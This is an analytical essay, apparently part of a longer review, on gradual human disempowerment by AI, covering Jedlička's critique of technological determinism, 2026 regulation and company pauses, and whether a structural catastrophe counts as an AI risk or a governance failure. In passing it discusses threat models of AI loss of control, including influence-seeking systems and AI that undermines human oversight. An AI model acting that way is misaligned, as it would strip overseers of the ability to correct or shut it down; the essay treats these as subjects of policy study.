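In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes new laws for companies like Anthropic, which he runs, and argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company, but it describes a real way for competition to favour restraint, at least while companies still compete for human staff.

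### Machine-breakers and screenwriters

Jedlička cites the Luddites and the Swing Riots as evidence that people rarely accept disruptive technology quietly. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers smashed machines they blamed for falling wages and lost work. The government sent in troops, Parliament made destroying stocking frames a capital crime, and the machines kept spreading.

The Swing Riots began in 1830, when farm workers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the rioters the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because the threshing machines didn't return on the old scale for years.

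Both revolts were responses to a gradual loss of work, not to an accident, which supports the view that people notice gradual losses. But they noticed because they were poor and getting poorer, and they could see which machine was to blame. Someone whose income was rising while their influence shrank would have less reason to revolt. British workers later won factory laws, legal trade unions and the vote, so resistance did change the terms on which industry used machines. However, industry still needed their labour at the time, so this history can't show what would happen if it didn't.

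In the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, people acted before the loss had happened. About 11,500 screenwriters stopped work for 148 days, over pay and staffing as well as AI. Their new three-year contract included several rules on AI:

- Studios can't treat text written by AI as a writer's work or as source material, which might otherwise have let them pay a writer less for "adapting" a chatbot's draft.
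- They can't require writers to use AI.
- They have to tell writers when material they hand over came from AI.

The contract didn't ban AI. Writers can use it if the studio agrees, and the two sides left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better able to organise than earlier workers were, though he says current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The screenwriters' strike shows that a group can notice a threat early and win protection. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the writers won by withholding work that the studios couldn't yet get from anyone else. The same strike might achieve little once AI can write the scripts.

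### What governments and companies did in 2026

California acted quickly after incidents involving driverless cars. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame on November 5, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars the next day. On November 11, the state barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the order didn't apply. Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets in California.

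Congress has moved more slowly. In mid-September, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models:

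- The **FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with backers in both parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

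The White House relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, six companies signed an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The administration has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. It was also considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

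Anthropic went further and, on its own, delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This slightly weakens Swoboda and colleagues' point that no laboratory would pause.

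But the delay may have gained very little time, because the company's other research continued. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a model to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

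In the same model, another of Anthropic's measures has a larger effect. The company waits 14 days before using each new AI model for research on better ones. If this continued throughout AI's takeoff, it would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone it by about three and a half to five months, according to the model. These estimates are uncertain and come from people who favour a much longer pause, but they suggest that a company can make a costly concession and barely change when AI could replace most office workers.

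Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This kind of reasoning could lead a society to continue at every point where it considers stopping, and it may be correct each time. Only an agreement with those rival states would remove this reason to continue.

### What the public wants

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. A more recent poll by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down, according to Hashim and colleagues.

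The Pew question is useful because it is about the ordinary spread of AI and doesn't mention a disaster. People who have noticed enough to worry could support a candidate or a union that wanted limits. But neither result shows what people would give up for those limits. Someone can want AI to slow down and still choose the cheaper insurance company that uses it, and a government that imposed limits would have to defend the higher prices.

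### Incidents and slow losses

California's freeway ban, a response to visible incidents, is good evidence that an institution can act within a week, before anyone is hurt. But the state has said it will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and nothing in the restriction protects people who drive for a living. If it leads to safer cars, they may replace drivers sooner. Regulation that works well after accidents could therefore speed up a gradual loss of human influence by removing the failures that would have made people hesitate.

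Anthropic's delay shows that an institution can also act on a forecast, without waiting for an accident. But the company was worried that its model might be stolen or have the wrong goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger in which secure, obedient AI makes people unnecessary. The SAFE AI Act comes a little closer to addressing that danger, since it would let the regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" at AI developers. That would keep people involved in building AI, but not in running banks, courts or armies.

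A researcher told CBS News in October that gradual disempowerment was "a civilization-scale problem". Marshall (2026) warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in Time, that key decisions across society could soon pass to machines. Some people have clearly noticed the possibility, but none of the year's main measures was primarily a response to it.

There are two partial exceptions from before 2026. The screenwriters' contract protected people's role in a job before AI had taken it, though only for one occupation. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to face important decisions, such as a refusal of credit, made entirely by a computer. Lawmakers passed it without a catastrophe to prompt them. But the law allows exceptions, including when a person consents, and an official who approves whatever the software recommends may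 satisfy it without using much judgement. No government seems yet to have taken back a large area of decisions from AI that was working well, on the grounds that people were losing influence.

This absence is weak evidence for the gradual accounts, because people haven't yet lost much influence to AI. A better test would be a case where a government limited AI that was cheap, safe and popular with its users. Such a limit would strongly support the critics if it lasted for ten years, its cost was substantial and other countries copied it. The gradual accounts would gain support if governments kept responding well to accidents but such limits failed repeatedly, particularly if they failed because companies threatened to move or paid for campaigns against them.

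California could provide an early case. If Waymo fixes its cars, the state will lose its stated reason for keeping them off the freeways, and lifting the ban would show only that the safety rules had worked. Legislators would face a more revealing decision later if driverless vehicles replaced most of the state's truck and taxi drivers without causing more accidents. They would have to decide whether the drivers' lost ability to stop traffic by going on strike was a reason to act.

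## Whether these accounts are still technologically determinist

In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly argues that the gradual accounts bring in the economy, culture and politics but still treat technology as what determines the outcome. Jedlička finds that they lack actors such as a legislature that has to weigh cheaper freight against truck drivers' bargaining power.

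### Jedlička's charge

Jedlička mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that their feedback is one-sided because job losses, surveillance and disinformation never provoke a response strong enough to slow the process, so people become "relatively static onlookers". Both accounts include hardly any conflict, and AI seems to spread in much the same way everywhere, even though the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions.

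He finds a purer example in a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a "technological singularity", an explosion in machine intelligence that transforms society. The model assumes that limited resources are the only outside disruption to this progress. Because such a model assumes that nobody interferes, it can't show that nobody would, though it may show what would happen in that case.

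In a footnote, Jedlička adds that he also means determinism as a method, a way of building scenarios that puts technical momentum first. Quoting a writer's hopeful remarks wouldn't settle this charge, because a writer can sincerely believe that people could stop AI and still write a scenario in which only AI changes.

### The missing mechanisms

People respond to what they think is happening. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have similar effects. When a company lays off staff because of its own bad decisions, the political effect may depend on whether the public blames AI.

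Shared beliefs can grow into movements. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it. He uses Karl Marx as a precedent for how a diagnosis can change the society it describes. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, workers' movements acted on the prediction, and their opponents organised in response.

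Early choices can also persist. Companies decide what data to train a model on and whether others can download it, and Jedlička calls the lasting traces of such decisions "foundational imprints". He cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, which is consistent with China's content rules. Later models could inherit this behavior. Differences between countries might last too. He thinks the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may be better placed to absorb job losses without serious unrest.

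AI may also enter family life. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Some children who grow up with AI carers might defend them as adults, while others might resist being watched and corrected by machines.

Adding more points at which events can branch makes any single storyline less likely, but it may not make the ending less likely. If a writer replaces one gradual story with ten equally likely ones, each has a 10% chance. If eight of them end with people powerless, the chance of that ending is 80%. Several of these mechanisms could make that ending more likely. Loyalists would protect the AI industry, attachment would make people reluctant to give AI up, and lock-in would make bad decisions harder to undo. Jedlička doesn't estimate how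 many branches lead elsewhere, and he says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

### The social singularity

Jedlička thinks society could change radically before a technical breakthrough in AI, whereas most writers assume the breakthrough comes first. People who expect the breakthrough may act on that expectation in ways that speed AI up, hold it back or prevent the breakthrough altogether. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society's development caused by the expectation of advanced AI. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and regulatory delays don't qualify by themselves.

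A forecast of runaway AI could therefore turn out wrong because it alarms people into action, though they might also ignore it. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 responded to an expected danger, but if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the delay redirected very little.

Jedlička doesn't say how large a change of direction has to be, which makes the idea hard to test. The idea also covers changes for the worse. If the United States and China each spend heavily on AI because they expect the other to build superintelligence first, their expectations have redirected AI's development. That social singularity would strengthen the competition on which the gradual accounts depend.

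He is more convincing when he says that nobody can predict the timing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 work he cites, imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person's threshold is zero, the next person's is one, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person's threshold is two instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

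The small size of today's protests against AI is therefore weak evidence about how large they could become. The example also helps explain why Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI surveillance, since a government that could identify and stop the first rioter would prevent the whole riot.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before any unrest, so thirty years without it wouldn't refute him. A revolt wouldn't necessarily refute the people he criticises either, because he accepts that a government might suppress it and set its society's path for decades, or permanently.

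### How the criticised writers can reply

Kulveit and colleagues attribute gradual disempowerment to incentives. Jedlička quotes their phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" as a sign that they simply extend present trends. "Natural" does suggest a process that runs by itself, but incentives are social, and legislatures change them whenever they tax or regulate something.

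Both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh also propose remedies, which would be pointless if they thought catastrophe inevitable.

The accounts do not ignore interpretation either, although Jedlička suggests they do. In the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, as in a bank run, expecting an outcome helps bring it about. They also briefly consider revolt and give a reason to think it would fail. But these examples support a narrower version of the charge, because in each, belief or conflict either makes matters worse or changes nothing.

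The gradual argument doesn't require that nobody pushes back, only that they push back too weakly. As an illustration with invented figures, put people's influence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year AI removes 3 points, and people use the influence they still have to win back 5% of its current level:

- At 80, they regain 4 points and lose 3, so their influence grows.
- At 50, they regain 2.5 points and lose 3, so it shrinks, and each loss leaves them less able to respond.

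The dividing line is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. If better institutions let people win back 7% a year, the line falls to about 43, and the society at 50 recovers too.

AI alone doesn't determine the result, because it does the same damage in every case while the result varies with how strong the institutions are and how early people act. But below the threshold, decline causes further decline, as the gradual accounts describe. Kulveit and colleagues would add that AI also makes influence harder to regain. Jedlička can fairly ask for more evidence of that, since their paper describes the decline in much more detail than any recovery.

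### Dafoe on competition and scale

A determinist argument isn't necessarily wrong. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe complained that "technological determinism" had become mostly a term critics used to dismiss claims. He thought it more useful as a name for a family of claims that emphasise technology's independence from people or its power to change society. MacKenzie and Wajcman separate the same two ideas.

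Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. Individual choices matter at a small scale, as when Edison designed a light bulb that could compete with gas, but they matter less over a century and across many countries. Every industrial country ended up with electric light, regardless of its earlier gas prices.

Dafoe's explanation is "military–economic adaptationism". States that refuse a useful technology risk losing wars to those that adopt it, and companies risk losing customers. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the idea, everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. Dafoe treats this as one case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", which can also cover cases where social choices play a larger part in selection.

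Japan's history illustrates both the freedom and its limit. From the early 1600s, the Tokugawa shoguns ruled a unified country that faced little foreign threat, and Japanese firearms changed very little for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about 20 years Japan was building a conscript army with modern rifles. Its rulers could neglect firearms as long as no rival could take advantage. They were free "locally" for two centuries, so the scale at which competition takes over can be very large.

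*Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, extends this reasoning to how states treat their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it argues that pressure from rivals strongly influences how far a state supports human flourishing. Even a technology that seems beneficial can reduce people's well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under competition, MacInnes and co-authors write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

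For example, if large armies of willing citizens win wars, a government gains by giving its citizens something to fight for. If small crews with drones win them, the government may do better to spend the money on drones. Unequal states could then become more common without anyone preferring them. This argument is close to Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord, but here rivalry between states explains how the machine changes society. By the same reasoning, a different technology could favour more equal states.

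Pressure from rivals varies. *Technological Change and the International System* found, in 200 years of data, that countries adopted new technologies faster when the international system was less dominated by a few states. It proposes that leaders facing more competition do more to speed up adoption because they fear attack or coercion. If so, the pace of adoption depends partly on politics between states. But slower adoption can still lead to the same outcome, and no government can simply choose a less competitive world.

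### Another kind of determinism, or a conditional claim

If competition is the main cause of catastrophe in these accounts, "economic determinism" might be a better name. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Leggett, who describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and argues that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. On this view, AI would mainly help corporations do what they already do. The name fits rivalry between states less well, because a country with no private companies might still automate its army to keep up with its neighbours.

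One can also state the argument as a conditional claim. If AI can replace people in nearly every role, and nobody restrains the competition to use it, people will probably lose control of their future. Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems adds the condition that training produces such systems. Someone can accept the claim while expecting none of its conditions to hold.

Most of the gradual accounts make conditional claims, and a conditional claim isn't determinist. But this distinction matters little if nobody can change the conditions. "If you keep falling, you will hit the ground" is also a conditional, but someone who has just stepped off a roof can't stop falling. Similarly, the gradual accounts come close to determinism if rivals can never agree to restrain themselves.

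*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that countries have to give up regulation to stay ahead in AI. It argues that countries don't have to choose between security and regulation, because the advantage that matters is being able to use a powerful technology while managing its risks. It cites a 2013 review of two decades of research, which found fairly well-established evidence that stricter regulation leads to more innovation. It also cites work by Kahneman and Renshon on biases that lead people to choose competition over cooperation. If leaders overestimate how much competition requires of them, better information might let them cooperate more.

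This is a good reply to the claim that competition rules out all regulation, but a weaker reply to the gradual disempowerment argument. The 2013 review concerned environmental rules, which a factory can often satisfy by inventing a cleaner process. Innovation would do much less to offset the cost of a rule that kept people in jobs AI could do more cheaply, because the extra cost comes from employing the people the rule protects.

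### Three tests

A strong technological determinist would say that AI advances regardless of society, that this advance fixes the outcome, and that different institutions wouldn't change the result. The main gradual accounts compare with that position as follows:

| Account | Does AI advance regardless of society? | Does its advance fix the outcome? | Would different institutions change the result? |
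|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Mostly assumed | No, people may solve the alignment problem | Partly, by giving people time and better ways to check AI |
| Critch | No, companies improve AI to beat their rivals | Nearly, if competition continues unchecked | Yes, if they bind almost every competitor |
| Hendrycks | No, competition drives it | No, but competition favours selfish AI | Yes, if they reduce the pressure to compete |
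| Kulveit and colleagues | Mostly assumed | No, but the risk is substantial | Yes, but a remedy in one area may cause trouble in another |
| Kasirzadeh | Mostly assumed | No, society also has to lose its resilience | Yes, if they repair damage faster than it builds up |

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is the least determinist of the five. The same AI systems could lead to collapse in a fragile society and to a few bad years in a resilient one. The perfect storm scenario is more open to Jedlička's complaint, because every harm in it makes the next one worse. Jedlička acknowledges that Kasirzadeh considers social causes in other work, including the stories people tell about AI.

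Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as fixed either. But they largely take AI's progress for granted and say little about how people's reactions might change it, so Jedlička's objection to their method is fair. The objection weakens any confidence that events will unfold as they describe, but it doesn't refute their conditional claim, because they can assume that AI keeps improving and ask what would follow.

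Christiano's account gives technology the largest role, since so much depends on what training produces. But it isn't fatalistic, because better institutions would help, mainly by giving researchers time and making AI's failures easier to see.

Critch comes closest to determinism about the outcome, since humanity dies out in every version of the production web story. But the cause is the competitive mechanism Dafoe describes, and Critch thinks that rules covering the whole market could weaken it. He is therefore more of a determinist about unrestrained competition than about AI. Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition, but he allows that a monopolist could get a safer result from the same technology.

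None of the five is strongly technologically determinist, but they all give society much more influence over how people use AI than over what kind of AI they build. Critch and Hendrycks attribute AI's progress to competition, which is a social cause, but in their stories public opposition rarely changes the direction of that progress. MacKenzie and Wajcman objected to this picture of technology arriving from outside society. Someone writing the next gradual scenario could answer this objection by letting one year's strikes, scandals and elections affect which AI systems companies try to build the following year.

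## Whether a structural catastrophe would be an AI risk or a governance failure

If society has a lot of influence over how people use AI, a gradual catastrophe could look more like a failure of government than a danger of AI. Suppose legislators let automated companies take over an economy, and people lose control of their future. Historians could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to blame the machines or the legislators.

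### What depends on the label

If funders see the problem as an AI risk, they will tend to pay machine learning researchers to test models. If they see it as a governance failure, they are more likely to pay economists and constitutional lawyers to study taxes, ownership and courts. 80,000 Hours suggests that work on gradual disempowerment needs people trained in history, sociology and political science as well as machine learning, but it recommends job openings in AI safety and policy, which a political scientist who studies how states treat their citizens might never see.

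The label also affects who pays for the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of advanced AI by more than 100 experts, notes that AI companies don't bear the cost of many of the harms AI causes and that their legal liability remains unclear. A judge who blames a harm on a defective product may order the developer to pay, but the victims or taxpayers usually pay if everyone blames bad policy.

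### Three tests

There are at least three ways to decide which label fits:

- **Causation:** Would the harm have happened without AI?
- **Intervention:** Would changing the AI prevent the harm, or would changing the institution?
- **Responsibility:** Who could have acted, and had a duty to?

Asking what caused a disaster, what would have prevented it most reliably, and who is to blame can give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose a heavy lorry brings down a bridge that a county has neglected for years. The bridge would have stood if the lorry had stayed away, so the lorry caused the collapse. But repairing the bridge would have prevented the collapse more reliably than redesigning lorries. If the county had ignored an inspector's warning, most people would blame the county.

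The tests also disagree about the kinds of catastrophe that the gradual accounts describe:

| | Would it happen without AI? | What would prevent it? | Who could have acted and had a duty to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state funded by AI stops answering to its citizens | Only in part, as in oil states | Mostly changes to the state | The government and legislators |
| Automated companies trade in a closed loop | No, because companies would need workers | Changing the goals of nearly all the companies' AI, or rules that bind nearly all the companies | Possibly nobody |
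| AI persuasion distorts an election | Often, because campaigns also mislead voters without AI | Changes to either | The campaign, the AI company and the election regulator |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the AI-funded state. Oil money can free a government from depending on its taxpayers, but only AI could also free it from depending on its officials and soldiers. But more obedient AI would only help such a government, so most remedies would have to change the state, for example by putting the automated police under independent courts. A developer whose accounting software generated the taxable profits would have no duty to decide how the state treated its citizens.

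Critch's production web, a closed loop of companies, may be the clear cause of a harm even though nobody has failed in a duty. A director who automates a company is usually fulfilling a duty to its shareholders. A competition authority has a duty to consumers, but they are enjoying low prices. A legislature could give an agency a duty to watch the whole market, but if companies can move abroad, no single legislature can stop the loop.

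In a close election, many things pass the causation test. Suppose candidate A would have beaten candidate B by 50.5% to 49.5%, but AI persuades 1.5% of all voters to switch from A to B, so B wins by 51% to 49%. AI passes the test because A would have won without it. But if a misleading television advertisement also moved 1.5% of voters from A to B, the advertisement would pass for the same reason, and an election regulator would need some other reason to concentrate on AI.

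### Harms that don't need AI

Companies have done great harm without AI. They began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, although doctors warned that it was poisonous. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Every government that allowed it could have banned it much earlier, so this looks like a governance failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about the current path of capitalism fits the view that a structural catastrophe would be one too.

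Katja Grace used corporations to test the argument for AI catastrophe itself. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), first set out the usual reasoning in three steps:

1. AI systems more capable than any person will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, because it is hard to give a system exactly the right ones.
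3. Systems with bad goals will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Grace then replaced the AI systems with corporations. Corporations also pursue goals that are hard to match to what people want, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take control of the future and leave it worthless. They do cause serious problems, but few people think they will end humanity. Grace concluded that the argument "proves too much", because it seems to establish something that most people have good reason to reject.

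One can reply that corporations are less dangerous than AI because they are made of people, who can partly restrain them, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but says the argument then has to include them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Kulveit and colleagues' central premise is that companies and states have served people because they needed them. A company that wants to dump poison in a river has to find employees willing to do it, and any of them might call a journalist. A fully automated company doesn't have this problem. Grace's objection therefore doesn't refute their argument, but it makes the argument depend heavily on how completely AI replaces people, since a company with ten human employees still has ten possible whistleblowers.

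The objection is harder to answer for the first part of Christiano's account, in which society pursues what it can measure. Corporations already pursue profit and share prices, so his argument depends on AI doing this so much more effectively that people can no longer correct the results.

### What AI makes possible

The best reason to call gradual disempowerment an AI risk is that no earlier governance failure could have made people unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal regimes needed people's work, and they also raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves, which would leave a company without even a human shareholder to hold responsible.

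This shows that AI is necessary for the catastrophe, but people don't usually blame everything that was necessary. They tend to blame whatever was unusual. A house fire needs oxygen, but an investigator will blame the faulty heater, because there is always oxygen in a house. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a dangerous process, an investigator might well blame an oxygen leak.

By that standard, AI is the natural thing to blame now, because every society so far has depended on people. That could change as AI becomes ordinary. If a country had relied on automated police for 50 years and its government then abolished elections, its citizens might blame the politicians who had left the police under the president's sole control. They might not think to blame AI, just as people today would not think to blame guns for a military coup.

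### When the risk belongs to the combination

Both labels assume that the harm can be divided between AI and institutions. Medicine has a well-known example where such a division fails. In 1979, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared American insulation workers, who had breathed in asbestos, with other men. These are approximate yearly deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 men:

| | Didn't smoke | Smoked |
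|---|---|---|
| No asbestos at work | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos at work | 58 | 602 |

Compared with men who had neither risk, asbestos alone added 47 deaths and smoking alone added 112, a total of 159, but the two together added 591. The other 432 deaths came from the combination, and no calculation can divide them between asbestos and smoking.

The intervention test doesn't divide the deaths between asbestos and smoking either. If the figures reflect cause and effect, then among men with both risks, removing asbestos alone would have prevented about 80% of the deaths, and removing smoking alone about 90%. These add up to 170% because either change would have prevented many of the same deaths.

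AI and weak institutions may combine in the same way. A democracy might survive either weak courts or automated police alone, but might not survive both together. Nobody has figures like Hammond's for this, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. If it is large, AI companies and governments could each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the disaster.

Engineers who study accidents often avoid choosing between human and technical causes. They use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for dangers in the interactions between machines, operators and managers, which can arise even when each part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI and includes gradual disempowerment among the ways people could lose control. *Engineering a Safer World*,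 an essay on AI loss of control, recommends that analysts "think up the chain", from the deployed system to its designers and then to the managers who set their goals and budgets. For an automated police force, the chain would continue up to the ministry that ordered it and the parliament that paid for it.

In the gradual accounts, a catastrophe is probably best described as both an AI risk and a governance failure, which resembles what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a structural perspective. But a shared risk is easy to neglect, because each party that could prevent a disaster may wait for another to do it. A law would still have to specify who must act first. For example, it can require a factory owner to remove asbestos without waiting for the workers to quit smoking, even though both contribute to lung cancer.

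### What the *International AI Safety Report* covers

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI. They class loss of control as a malfunction and focus on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In a footnote, they also mention "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI for decisions and other important functions of society.

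The chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. Most of the evidence on autonomy concerns individuals, such as doctors who lose skills or users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such effects could build up across the economy, politics and society until they cross a threshold, but call this highly speculative and say there is no good way to measure it.

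Douglas, Duvenaud, Kasirzadeh and Kapoor were all in the assessment's writing group, so the group knew the arguments when it left out a fuller treatment of them. It may have done so because the project's purpose is to summarise scientific evidence, and there is much more evidence about individual users than about whole societies. But a government that relied on this assessment would learn much more about AI that evades its overseers than about institutions that no longer need people.

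### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, but not Meta.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The election case could fall under harmful manipulation. The AI-funded state probably wouldn't count as loss of control, which the chapter defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The government in that case could shut down every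 model it used but wouldn't want to.

Developers also have to look for other risks. Samwald and colleagues tell them to draw on a list of examples that includes threats to democratic processes and economic security, and concentration of power. Structural harm can therefore qualify, but each developer judges for itself whether its model poses such a risk. The risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If companies replaced most of their workers with cheap, older models, the effect on society could be enormous without meeting that condition.

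### What the companies' frameworks leave out

Bengio and colleagues compare 12 companies' safety frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts or does research autonomously. Google, NVIDIA and G42 include manipulation, and xAI and Naver name loss of control. NVIDIA and Cohere also cover unlawful discrimination. None of the 12 lists a gradual loss of human influence over the economy or the state as a covered risk. Some frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's. A new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

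OpenAI's selection criteria help explain the omission. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment would be severe and, if its proponents are right, eventually irremediable. But nobody can yet measure it well, and it might never look new in any particular model.

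The last of these criteria is also hard to apply to persuasion, which isn't among the three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that persuasion could be impossible to undo once started, because the people who would have to undo it would have been persuaded not to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific regulatory obligations, does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that the EU's code names. This suggests that regulators can widen what a company assesses.

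Another obstacle is that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If each of 50 successive models raised some risk by 1% of its previous level, no single increase would seem alarming, but together they would raise the risk by about 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64).

A company could reasonably reply that testing a model can't show whether a state will still need its taxpayers, so governments should deal with that danger. This is a good reason to leave the danger out of a company's framework, if a public body takes it on. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators who start from a company's list of risks may overlook the ones it left to governments.
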